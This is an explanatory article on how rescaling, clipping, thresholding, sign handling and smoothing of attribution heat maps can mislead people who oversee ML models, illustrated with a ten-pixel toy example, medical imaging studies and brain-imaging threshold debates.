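# Cosmetic post-processing of interpretability displays and how it can mislead overseers

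## From a model's numbers to the picture an overseer sees

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work produces pictures. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that uses almost seven million learned numbers to turn a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels into a score for pneumonia. Nobody can make sense of those numbers by reading them, but a person can take in a heat map, which shows the same X-ray with the areas that contributed most to the score in red or yellow.

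Before people see a heat map, somebody has usually rescaled it, trimmed its extremes, smoothed it and chosen its colours. Such steps are called cosmetic post-processing when they happen after the analysis of the model is over. They often only tidy the display, but they can also change what a viewer concludes about the model.

That matters most when the viewer is an overseer, meaning anyone who relies on a display to judge whether a model is safe or sound. Auditors, regulators, clinicians and developers can all be overseers. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* describes using heat maps to check whether a heart-screening network was responding to pacemakers and other implants, which could reveal the diagnosis. It also notes a growing worry that such maps create a false sense of assurance. Displays for clinicians usually put a heat map beside each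 prediction. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) states the assumption behind this practice, which is that a reader will notice when the model is using the wrong part of the image.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map is the array of numbers behind a heat map. It scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, word or region, by how much that part contributed to the model's output. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven other names for it, including "saliency map".

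The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. Make one pixel a tiny bit brighter, leave the rest alone, and see what happens to the model's score for pneumonia. A steep rise gives that pixel a large positive number, a fall gives it a negative one, and no change gives zero. Calculus supplies the answer for every pixel in a single pass:

$$M_c(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains why the gradient of $S_c(x)$, the model's score for class $c$ on image $x$, can show which pixels matter. In a linear model, $S_c(x)=w^\top x+b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ measures the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to any one image it can be approximated by a linear model whose weights are the gradient. Even these early maps were not quite raw gradients. For a colour image,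 Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept only the largest one among the colour channels at each pixel.

Gradients have a blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that fits on one line, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1 at all. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along the straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input, and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance that pixel has travelled:

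$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-line example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. For any model the method applies to, the scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets a reader treat the map as dividing the output among the pixels.

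*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works at a late stage of an image network, where the picture has shrunk to a stack of small grids, one for each pattern the network has learned to detect. The method weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero. For the VGG network, the result is only 14 by 14 cells. Software then enlarges it to the size of the image, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers 256 pixels. Much of the softness of the familiar blobs comes from this enlargement. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM are both still taught as standard methods, for example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

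### The chain from model to judgement

A model produces a score, and an attribution method takes the model and its input and returns an array of numbers. Post-processing is any operation on that array before a person sees it. A colormap, the rule that turns each number into a colour, then makes the array visible, usually as a layer over the original image with a legend and a caption. This finished product is the display, and the overseer makes a decision after looking at it. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) makes the point that an overseer sees only the display, and separates distortion by the method from distortion by the visualization. An overseer can be misled by the method, by the display or by their own reading of it.

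Problems with the attribution method itself are easy to find. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard network labels "greyhound". For the same model and photograph, the input gradient highlights the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. No one knows the true explanation, so a viewer can't check either map against it. *Feature salience* (2026) raises a subtler possibility, that a map may highlight a brain lesion because lesions stand out from the surrounding tissue, whether or not the lesion informed the prediction.

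Even the name of a method may not identify the calculation that produced the map. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, cut an image into patches and lack the kind of grids Grad-CAM expects. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these networks anyway. They describe six places inside a transformer block where software might get a substitute for the grids. Most of the 175 papers do not fully explain how they adapted the method.

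Heat maps published by Zech and colleagues show how post-processing can mislead a viewer. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, which it did almost perfectly. They divided each image into 49 regions and, to make the strongest regions stand out, subtracted the map's average from every region. The resulting maps of individual X-rays show a hot spot on a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The caption states that the maps show only the most influential regions, but a viewer who skips it could reasonably conclude that the network relied on the token and that cropping it out would stop the network from identifying the hospital. In fact, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

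An overseer can draw the wrong conclusion even when the method and display are both good. A map that highlights the lungs shows where the evidence was, and the overseer may conclude that the model recognised pneumonia there. The model could equally have picked up the texture that one manufacturer's scanner leaves on lung tissue.

People can also falsify explanations on purpose, but the subject here is ordinary choices that developers and researchers usually make in good faith.

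### A test for cosmetic post-processing

One question separates cosmetic post-processing from the rest: does the operation consult the model again? If it does not, it is cosmetic.

Blurring a finished map is cosmetic. The software replaces each score with an average of its neighbours and needs nothing except the map. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed, gives a result that can look much like a blur, but it gets there differently. It makes $n$ copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a new gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

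$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Setting $n=50$ requires fifty new computations on the model. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond that number. The average contains information about how the model behaves on inputs near the image, which the original map did not contain.

The line belongs here because cosmetic operations cannot add information about the model. They can only discard it, rearrange it, or make it easier to see. If two different models give the same attribution map for the same image, any cosmetic operation applied in the same way to both maps will produce identical displays, because it has no other information about the models. Some cosmetic operations do add information from other sources, such as one that spreads scores along the outlines of objects in the image. The display then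 looks richer for reasons unrelated to the model.

The test applies to single steps, and its results sometimes differ from the usual labels. Grad-CAM's published formula includes setting negative totals to zero, but that step and the enlargement after it are both cosmetic because neither involves the model. SmoothGrad is not cosmetic by this test, though the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it under "postprocessing for denoising", a sensible heading for describing the technique's purpose.

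Passing the test does not guarantee quality. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) notes that SmoothGrad often gives sharper-looking pictures but inherits the weaknesses of whichever method it averages. Calling a step "cosmetic" is also not a criticism. An overseer cannot use an unreadable map, and a good cosmetic step can make it legible.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map can be easy to read and still be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. The worst case for the judge may be an explanation that is convincing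 but doesn't reflect the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answers. So neither users' approval nor their success is evidence that an explanation is faithful. They add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies, and that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

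Researchers still often rely on plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, a 2023 paper on explainable AI (XAI), cites a survey in which 181 papers evaluated their explanations numerically and 68 of those measured plausibility, typically by checking how well a map overlaps with the regions a human would mark.

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported a test of how informative that overlap is, using two networks and X-rays from the hospital that supplied their training data, from Stanford and from Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions for each network. They scored the Grad-CAM maps by "anatomical enrichment", which is the share of the attribution that falls inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest takes up. A value of 1 means the attribution is no more concentrated in the chest than elsewhere. For one of the networks, the typical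 value when it reported a finding was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and mistaken findings, so a map can highlight the area a radiologist would want it to even when the decision is wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, enrichment scored 0.484 at detecting this network's mistaken findings at the training hospital. The model's margin, the distance between its score and its decision threshold, scored 0.646. Enrichment did carry some signal for this network in Hanoi (0.618), but the margin still scored higher (0.685).

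### Two errors, and a strip of ten pixels

An overseer may conclude that a model is sound when it depends on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to use. This false reassurance can put a defective model into a hospital. An overseer may also raise a false alarm by suspecting a shortcut that the model does not use, which can keep a good model out of the hospital or lead its developers to repair something that works.

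In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found a way to measure two errors, missing a spurious signal and raising a false alarm. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the pre-puberty children in a training set, so that the model trained on them relied on the tag to estimate age. To confirm this, they added the tag to images that the model had placed in other age groups and required that more than 85% of them switch to the pre-puberty group. They compared this model with a normal one, which had a switching rate below 10%. If the two models' maps look alike on images without the tag, an overseer who doesn't know about the tag gets no warning. If the maps look alike on images with the tag, the normal model's map can raise a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues found attribution methods susceptible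 to both errors, and a good display cannot correct a map that was already misleading when the method produced it.

Sometimes, though, the map contains the warning, and whether the overseer sees it depends on the display. In a toy example, an image is ten pixels wide and one pixel high. Pixels 4 to 7 show the object the model is meant to recognise, pixel 10 shows a tag, and the rest are background.

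| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | – | – | – | object | object | object | object | – | – | tag |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The scores sum to 13. If they come from a method with completeness, the model's output is 13 points higher for this image than for the baseline. The object's four pixels account for 3 − 2 + 4 + 2 = 7 of those points, the tag's single pixel for 5, and a stray background pixel for 1. The object has the larger total, but the tag has the highest score of any single pixel on the strip.

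The object's enrichment score would not raise much concern. The object has 7/13 of the attribution on 4/10 of the strip, which gives a score of about 1.35, comfortably above 1. The same calculation for the tag gives about 3.85. Someone reading the raw numbers would worry about the tag, because more than a third of the attribution falls on a single pixel that has nothing to do with the object.

An overseer can also check this worry. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping the markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. The equivalent on the strip is to replace pixel 10 with its baseline value and run the model again.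 If the model simply adds up its evidence, the total will drop from 13 to 8. In a real network, where pixels interact, it could drop by more or hardly at all.

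## Choosing sign, range and threshold

The ten-pixel strip has one score per pixel, but a colour photograph has three, because an image file stores separate values for red, green and blue and an attribution method scores each of them. Software has to merge the three scores before it can draw a heat map. Someone also has to choose what to do with negative scores, how bright the strongest pixel should look and whether to leave out the weak ones. Often, whoever wrote the software's default settings has already made these choices.

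### Merging the colour channels

Julia-XAI, a set of explanation tools for the Julia programming language, offers several merging rules. For a pixel whose channels have the scores $r$, $g$ and $b$, the main ones are:

$$\text{sum}=r+g+b,\qquad \text{norm}=\sqrt{r^2+g^2+b^2},\qquad \text{maxabs}=\max(|r|,|g|,|b|)$$

Suppose one pixel has channel scores of 3, −3 and 0, and another has 1, 1 and 1. The sum gives 0 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so the first disappears from the display. The norm gives about 4.2 and 1.7, and maxabs gives 3 and 1, so under either rule the first pixel is more than twice as bright.

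Each rule has its merits. If the scores come from a method with completeness, only the sum preserves their total, and the first pixel's net contribution is zero. But the model did respond strongly to that pixel's colour, in two directions that cancelled. An overseer looking for a shortcut such as a coloured pen mark would want to know about that response.

Julia-XAI and Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch models, both sum the channels by default. The norm and maxabs are never negative, so choosing either discards the sign.

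### Signed, absolute or positive-only scores

A display can show positive and negative scores in different colours. It can instead show only the size of each score, $|a_i|$, or only the positive part, $\max(a_i,0)$, which leaves pixels with negative scores blank.

With the signs kept, the object has 7/13 of the strip's total (54%) and the tag has 5/13 (38%). Taking absolute values makes pixel 5, which counted against the label, seem to support it. The total rises to 17, so the object's share grows to 11/17 (65%) and the tag's falls to 5/17 (29%). The model now looks less dependent on the tag, although it has not changed.

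Positive-only displays have a different weakness, which is that they hide shortcuts that count as evidence against a label. If the tag came from a clinic where nearly everyone is healthy, its score for disease might be −5. A positive-only display would leave pixel 10 blank, and the model would appear to the overseer to rely almost entirely on the object. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* gives positive-only as the default for the company's explanation service, but recommends looking at negative scores when debugging a model.

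The sign can reasonably be dropped for raw gradients, where it shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ordinary photographs. The handwritten digits in their dataset are always white, so there a positive gradient does indicate support for the class. The argument for dropping the sign is weaker for Integrated Gradients, where a negative score already means that the pixel's actual value, compared with the baseline, counted against the label.

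Sundararajan and colleagues consider it dangerous to ignore the sign of the scores, because maps from two very different networks can then look alike, which complicates tests that compare a trained network with a randomised one. They noticed that negative scores arise in two ways. Some sit next to positive scores along the edge of a single feature, probably because the network is detecting the edge, and these mostly add clutter. Occasionally a whole feature is negative because it counts against the label, and viewers should see this. Since nobody can tell beforehand which kind a map will contain, they advise showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they prove mostly redundant.

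### Setting the scale

A colormap needs numbers in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide to an open-source attribution library, describes two ways of getting there. The default stretches the scores from the minimum to the maximum:

$$v_i=\frac{a_i-\min(a)}{\max(a)-\min(a)}$$

The alternative keeps a score of zero in the middle of the range:

$$v_i=\frac12+\frac{a_i}{2\max_j|a_j|}$$

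Zennit's default colours run from blue at 0, through white at 0.5, to red at 1. The strip's scores run from −2 to 5, so the default scaling puts white at their midpoint, 1.5, and every pixel below that turns blue. Six pixels are therefore blue, although only one has a negative score, four are at zero and pixel 2 is positive. Pixel 5, at −2, is also as deep a blue as the tag, at 5, is red. The guide demonstrates this problem on a pattern of ripples, where the default makes the attribution look "predominantly negative", and it recommends the zero-centred formula for signed scores. However, the misleading combination of colours and scaling is still the default. Julia-XAI centres on zero by default, so the same strip would have one blue pixel.

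Both formulas also remove the overall scale of the scores. Dividing every score on the strip by 100 leaves the display unchanged, because the factor cancels out. The tag contributed 5 points to the model's output on the original strip and 0.05 on the weaker one, but an overseer comparing the two displays cannot tell that one tag matters a hundred times more than the other.

The remedy is to put all the images on a common scale. Julia-XAI has a setting for this, which its documentation suggests for comparing maps of the same output. By default, it scales each image separately so that no heat map depends on which other images the user processed with it. A common scale can also hide detail in weak maps. If the two strips shared one, the weaker would reach only a hundredth of the stronger one's intensity and look blank. This would show its strength accurately, but readers could not see where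 its scores lie.

Captum warns the programmer that results may mislead when the number it divides by is below 0.00001. The weaker strip would not trigger this warning, because its strongest score is 0.05, and the warning does not appear on the picture anyway. Captum includes a colour bar only on request, and the bar wouldn't help much here. The library rescales the scores before drawing, so the bar would run from 0 to 1 for both strips. An overseer needs the divisor to compare them.

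### Clipping and coverage

Attribution maps usually have a few pixels with scores far above all the others. If the software gives the strongest pixel full brightness and scales everything else in proportion, most of the map goes dark. Smilkov and colleagues found that some maps came out almost entirely black unless they capped the extreme values, and that a cap at the 99th percentile was enough. This operation, called clipping, replaces each score above a limit $\tau$ with the limit:

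$$a_i'=\min(a_i,\tau)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues worked out what clipping gains and loses, as part of a wider attempt to say what a good display should do. They propose four principles. Graphical Integrity means that the picture reflects the numbers in their true proportions, so that a feature with twice the attribution looks twice as bright. (They admit that this is hard to achieve exactly, because human perception of brightness is not linear.) Coverage means that a large share of the important features is visible. Morphological Clarity asks for clear shapes instead of speckle, and Layer Separation asks that the viewer can still see the original image as well as the attribution. Coverage was their own addition to principles already standard in visualization or computer vision. For a set $V$ of visible pixels, it comes to:

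$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in V}|a_i|}{\sum_i|a_i|}$$

Their running example is a photograph of a fireboat spraying water, which a standard network labels correctly. They computed Integrated Gradients, kept the positive scores and scaled them in proportion. The result highlights the jets of water on the left but misses those on the right and the structure of the boat. It looks much like a picture of only the 500 strongest pixels, which hold just 7.7% of the attribution. The same problem appeared across 63 images and three attribution methods, where a display would have to show about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels to include 80% of the attribution.

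If we add up the fireboat's positive pixel scores from the strongest down, the pixel that brings the sum to 75% of the total has a score about 25 times smaller than the strongest. Screens commonly use brightness levels from 0 to 255, so if the strongest pixel gets 255, this one gets about 10, which a viewer can't distinguish from black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduces the ratio to 5, so the same pixel gets about 50 and becomes visible, but the top 1% of pixels all become equally bright.

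In the fireboat example, showing the scores in proportion and without adjustment would hide most of the evidence, even though a developer might think that is the honest course. This is the best argument for cosmetic post-processing.

Clipping the ten-pixel strip at 3 makes pixels 4, 6 and 10 equally bright, so the tag no longer stands out as the strongest pixel. Clipping only loses information here, because the strip has no long tail of faint scores to make visible.

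A clipping percentage in a caption can also be ambiguous, because it may refer to total attribution or to the number of pixels. Captum's default of 2% gives full intensity to the strongest pixels that together hold 2% of the total attribution. On the fireboat, where 500 pixels hold 7.7%, that would be at most about 130 pixels. Clipping at the 99th percentile counts pixels instead, and affects about 10,000 of them in a million-pixel image.

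#### The retina example and the doctors' preferences

Sundararajan and colleagues also tried clipping on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. For one photograph, the network agreed with a panel of specialists that the disease was severe. The unclipped display missed many of the small bulges and bleeds in the blood vessels, especially at the lower right, and only faintly showed the abnormal vessels important for recognising severe disease. Clipping at the 30th and 95th percentiles brought these signs out. Both ophthalmologists who assessed the image preferred the clipped version.

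The clipped display also highlighted a notch in the photograph, which has nothing to do with the disease. The researchers suggest that some makes of camera may have been used disproportionately for photographs of certain grades, and that the network learned to use the notch as a result. They did not test this explanation, but it is the kind of lead an overseer needs to see.

They then ran a larger comparison with five ophthalmologists. For each of 87 photographs, two of the five graded the disease, then saw clipped and unclipped displays of the same attribution map side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their assessment. The doctors preferred the unclipped display by about two to one, although it more often missed important features. The clipped display more often highlighted irrelevant features, and the doctors did not value further coverage once a display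 covered the essentials. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that their clipping had probably been too aggressive and suggested giving users a slider.

In a second comparison, using 51 photographs, the doctors preferred outlines around the highlighted regions to the clipped display, again by about two to one, even though the outlines missed more features. In 31 of the 36 cases where a doctor did not prefer the outlines, the reason was missed features. Nobody compared the outlines with the unclipped display.

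The study measured which displays ophthalmologists preferred when grading a patient, not whether any display made the grades more accurate or helped anyone find a fault in the network. For finding faults, these preferences may even be misleading. An ophthalmologist would rightly call a notch irrelevant to the patient's eye and would mark down a display that highlighted it, but an auditor would want to see it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a highlight an expert finds irrelevant may reveal a defect in the model, or a real sign of disease that people have not learned to use, and that tuning displays until they agree with experts would encourage confirmation bias.

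### Cutting off weak scores

Thresholding works at the other end of the range. The software keeps a score if its size reaches some limit $t$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$a_i'=\begin{cases}a_i & \text{if } |a_i|\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table compares the operations so far on the strip. The shares are of the total that remains after each operation.

| Operation | Pixels 1 to 10 | Object's share | Tag's share |
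|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 0, 3, −2, 4, 2, 0, 0, 5 | 54% | 38% |
| Absolute values | 0, 1, 0, 3, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0, 5 | 65% | 29% |
| Positive only | 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, 5 | 60% | 33% |
| Clip at 3 | 0, 1, 0, 3, −2, 3, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 60% | 30% |
| Cut below 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 58% | 42% |
| Cut below 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% |

Hiding values below 5 leaves only the tag visible, so the model appears to ignore the object completely. Readers could make a similar mistake about the metal token when looking at the hospital maps that Zech and colleagues published.

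Thresholds can also produce false reassurance. Suppose there is no tag, and the same 5 points come from a faint scanner texture, one each at pixels 1, 3, 8, 9 and 10. The scores are now 1, 1, 1, 3, −2, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1. The total is still 13, and 46% of it lies outside the object. A cut at 3 removes every background pixel and leaves two bright pixels on the object. A shortcut spread thinly over an image is therefore much easier to hide than one concentrated in a corner, however much the model depends on it.

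By default, Google Cloud's service hides scores below the 62nd percentile, according to its programming reference, *Class ExplanationMetadata.InputMetadata.Visualization (1.48.0)*. The sample settings in the company's guide raise this to the 70th, and Keras' *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, a code example that many people could copy, also uses 70. These percentiles are fixed regardless of how a particular model spreads its attribution. The reference also says that the upper limit, the 99.9th percentile, "excludes" scores above it. Removing the strongest pixels is very different from capping them, so an overseer should find out which the software does.

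Pixel 5, with its score of −2, shows how much the defaults differ. It is the strip's only evidence against the label.

| Software | Sign | Top of the range | Weak scores | Pixel 5 on the strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | Kept | Highest score | Shown | Deepest blue |
| Julia-XAI | Kept | Largest absolute score | Shown | Medium blue |
| Captum | Dropped | Strongest 2% of attribution at full intensity | Shown | The same blue as pixel 7, which supports the label |
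| Google Cloud | Positive only | 99.9th percentile | Hidden below the 62nd percentile | Blank |

Defaults can vary even within one package. Julia-XAI uses greyscale for plain gradients and blue, white and red for gradients multiplied by the input, so two maps may look different partly because of their presets.

### All-or-nothing thresholds in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers have argued about thresholds for much longer. Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, and researchers calculate how strong the evidence is that each small volume, or voxel, responded to a task. Published pictures usually colour only the voxels that pass a test of statistical significance. The test is justified because, among many thousands of noisy voxels, some will look active by chance. A heat map's cut at the 62nd percentile has no such justification, because it doesn't test for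 chance.

Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) argue that even in brain imaging the practice does more harm than good. They want researchers to highlight the strongest results while still showing as much of the rest as possible. Their main evidence comes from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), which gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team analysed the scans in its own way and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*).

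The teams often gave different answers, and NARPS became a standard citation for the unreliability of brain imaging. But the teams had also submitted their maps without thresholds, and when Taylor and colleagues compared these, they found mostly the same patterns at different strengths. The original NARPS paper had already noted this agreement, although later papers mostly cite the disagreement.

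The strip can show how a threshold turns agreement into disagreement. Let one team obtain the original scores and a second team obtain the same scores multiplied by 0.7. With a threshold of 3, the first team reports pixels 4, 6 and 10, and the second reports only pixel 10. A common measure of overlap between two sets of pixels $A$ and $B$ is the Dice coefficient:

$$D=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

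The overlap between the first two teams is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A third team's scores are half the original, so none pass the threshold and its overlap with the first team is zero. But the correlation between any two of the three unthresholded strips is 1.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, made the same comparison with real maps from nine NARPS teams. Three of the nine looked almost empty with a threshold, but when it was removed, two of them had a pattern similar to most of the others, and the third still showed very little. Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues, in the poster *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them*, also found a few maps with inverted signs.

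The reanalysis is convincing about where the teams found activity, but correlation doesn't measure strength, so it can't show whether the differences in strength matter. Someone who needed a yes or no for one region would still have received different answers from different teams.

*Go Figure* contains two further demonstrations. In the first, Taylor and colleagues took a NARPS analysis of 47 people and removed them one at a time. The unthresholded pattern hardly changed, but removing one person reduced the number of significant clusters by 25%, and removing another increased it by 18%. One cluster disappeared and later came back.

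The second demonstration uses an attention task. In one slice of the brain, the full data show a response on the right and a weaker one in the matching place on the left. The usual threshold removes the weaker response and leaves a single active cluster, so a reader would naturally conclude that the response is one-sided. The researchers then display three other patterns that would give exactly the same thresholded picture: one with the opposite response on the left, one with no response there, and one that is probably noise throughout.

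### Transparent thresholding

The alternative that Taylor and colleagues recommend dates from 2012, when Allen, Erhardt and Calhoun proposed it. It keeps the threshold but stops using it to delete things. The researcher chooses a threshold $t$ in the usual way. The software draws everything that passes it at full opacity, with an outline around it. Everything else stays in the picture but fades as its score $s_i$ gets weaker. In *Go Figure* the fading is quadratic, which one can write as:

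$$\text{opacity}_i=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{|s_i|}{t}\right)^2\right)$$

On the original strip with $t=3$, pixels 4, 6 and 10 are opaque and outlined. Pixels 5 and 7 have an opacity of 4/9 (44%), and pixel 2 has 1/9 (11%). On the version with the scanner texture, all six background pixels, which the ordinary threshold hid, appear as a faint haze at 11% opacity.

For brain images, Taylor and colleagues suggest using colour to show the estimated size of the response and opacity to show the strength of the statistical evidence, so that a tiny but statistically significant effect looks tiny. An ordinary attribution map has only one number per pixel, so that number would have to determine both colour and opacity.

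*Go Figure* answers researchers' many objections one by one. Some consider a strict threshold essential to rigour and fear that anything weaker will fill the literature with false positives. Taylor and colleagues reply that the method still marks exactly the same significant regions, and that the threshold is a convention. A result with an error rate of 5.01% hardly differs from one with 5%, but the usual picture leaves it out. Others accept that the threshold is arbitrary but think it at least treats all studies equally. Taylor and colleagues disagree because scanners, noise and the number of participants vary, so the same threshold hides more in one study than in another.

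Another complaint is that the extra detail complicates a simple story and leaves authors with too many regions to discuss. The reply is that authors need not discuss every region, and that readers should know if many results fall just short of the threshold. This answer is less complete than the others, because the ophthalmologists in Sundararajan and colleagues' study mostly preferred another display to the clipped one, which showed more of the data.

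Some researchers would rather publish the usual picture and put the full data in a public archive. Taylor and colleagues favour sharing data but doubt that it can correct a first impression, since few readers will download the files and draw their own maps. For example, the NARPS reanalysis came out three years after the original study and had much less influence. Taylor and colleagues also cite a well-known study that put a dead salmon in a scanner to show that researchers must correct for testing thousands of voxels at once. Its text says that the apparent brain activity vanished after the correction, but its only picture shows the uncorrected result, and many people still cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

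Taylor and colleagues argue that a researcher who chooses a cut-off makes part of the clinician's decision in advance. This is their answer to clinicians who may say they need definite regions, particularly for surgery. A clinician who needs a sharp boundary can still get one from a transparent display, but nobody can recover the missing scores from an all-or-nothing picture.

Several brain-imaging packages now offer transparent thresholding. The journal version of the paper, by Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Nature Methods*. The case for transparent thresholding is based on worked examples rather than experiments that measured whether readers reach better conclusions.

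Attribution maps would also need a gentler fade. To cover 75% of the attribution in the fireboat image, a display has to include pixels that score only a fifth of the 99th-percentile value. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, quadratic fading would give the weakest of these pixels an opacity of 1/25, or 4%, and a viewer would probably not see them. Fading in proportion to the score would give them 20%.

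## Smoothing and filtering the map

Smoothing calculates each pixel's new score from its own score and those of its neighbours, whereas clipping and thresholding change each score separately. Smoothing can therefore move the peak of a map from one part of the image to another. Developers mostly use it to remove speckle, because raw gradient maps often look like static.

### Blurs and other filters

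A Gaussian blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. A neighbour at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, so nearby pixels count most and a larger $\sigma$ gives a wider blur. The pattern of weights is the kernel. The simplest kernel gives equal weight to a pixel and its two immediate neighbours:

$$a_i'=\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i+a_{i+1}}{3}$$

On the ten-pixel strip, pixel 10 has no neighbour on its right, so the software has to fill in a value. If it uses zeros beyond the edge, the scores become 0.33, 0.33, 1.33, 0.33, 1.67, 1.33, 2.00, 0.67, 1.67, 1.67. The tag had the highest score before smoothing, but the peak is now pixel 7, inside the object, and a threshold of 1.8 removes the tag. If the software repeats the edge value instead, pixel 10 becomes (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.33, which makes the tag the peak by a wide margin, and every other pixel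 stays the same. The choice matters because shortcuts can sit near an edge, like the metal token in the corner of Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

Averaging also hides the strip's only evidence against the label, raising pixel 5 from −2 to 1.67 because its neighbours' scores outweigh its own. If positions beyond the edge count as zero, the total falls from 13 to 11.33, because a third of the tag's score goes to a position outside the strip.

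Other filters take the highest or lowest score in a window instead of the average. Max-pooling a map replaces each score with the highest in its window. Morphological opening takes the lowest score in each window, then the highest in each window of the result, which removes bright spots narrower than the window. Closing applies the two steps in the reverse order and fills narrow dark gaps. The table shows what each filter does to the strip when the window is three pixels wide.

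| Operation | Pixels 1 to 10 | Peak | Left after a cut at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, zeros beyond the edge | 0.33, 0.33, 1.33, 0.33, 1.67, 1.33, 2.00, 0.67, 1.67, 1.67 | Pixel 7 | Pixel 7 |
| Average, edge value repeated | 0.33, 0.33, 1.33, 0.33, 1.67, 1.33, 2.00, 0.67, 1.67, 3.33 | Pixel 10 | Pixels 7 and 10 |
| Max-pooling | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 2, 5, 5 | Pixels 9 and 10 | Pixels 3 to 10 |
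| Closing | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 2, 2, 2, 5 | Pixel 10 | Pixels 4 to 10 |
| Absolute values, then opening | 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | Pixels 4 to 7 | Pixels 4 to 7 |

Opening gives the most reassuring picture and also the most misleading one. The object is evenly lit and everything else is blank, because opening has removed the tag, which is only one pixel wide. Closing instead makes the object and the tag look like one continuous region by filling the two empty pixels between them.

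### Enlarging a coarse grid

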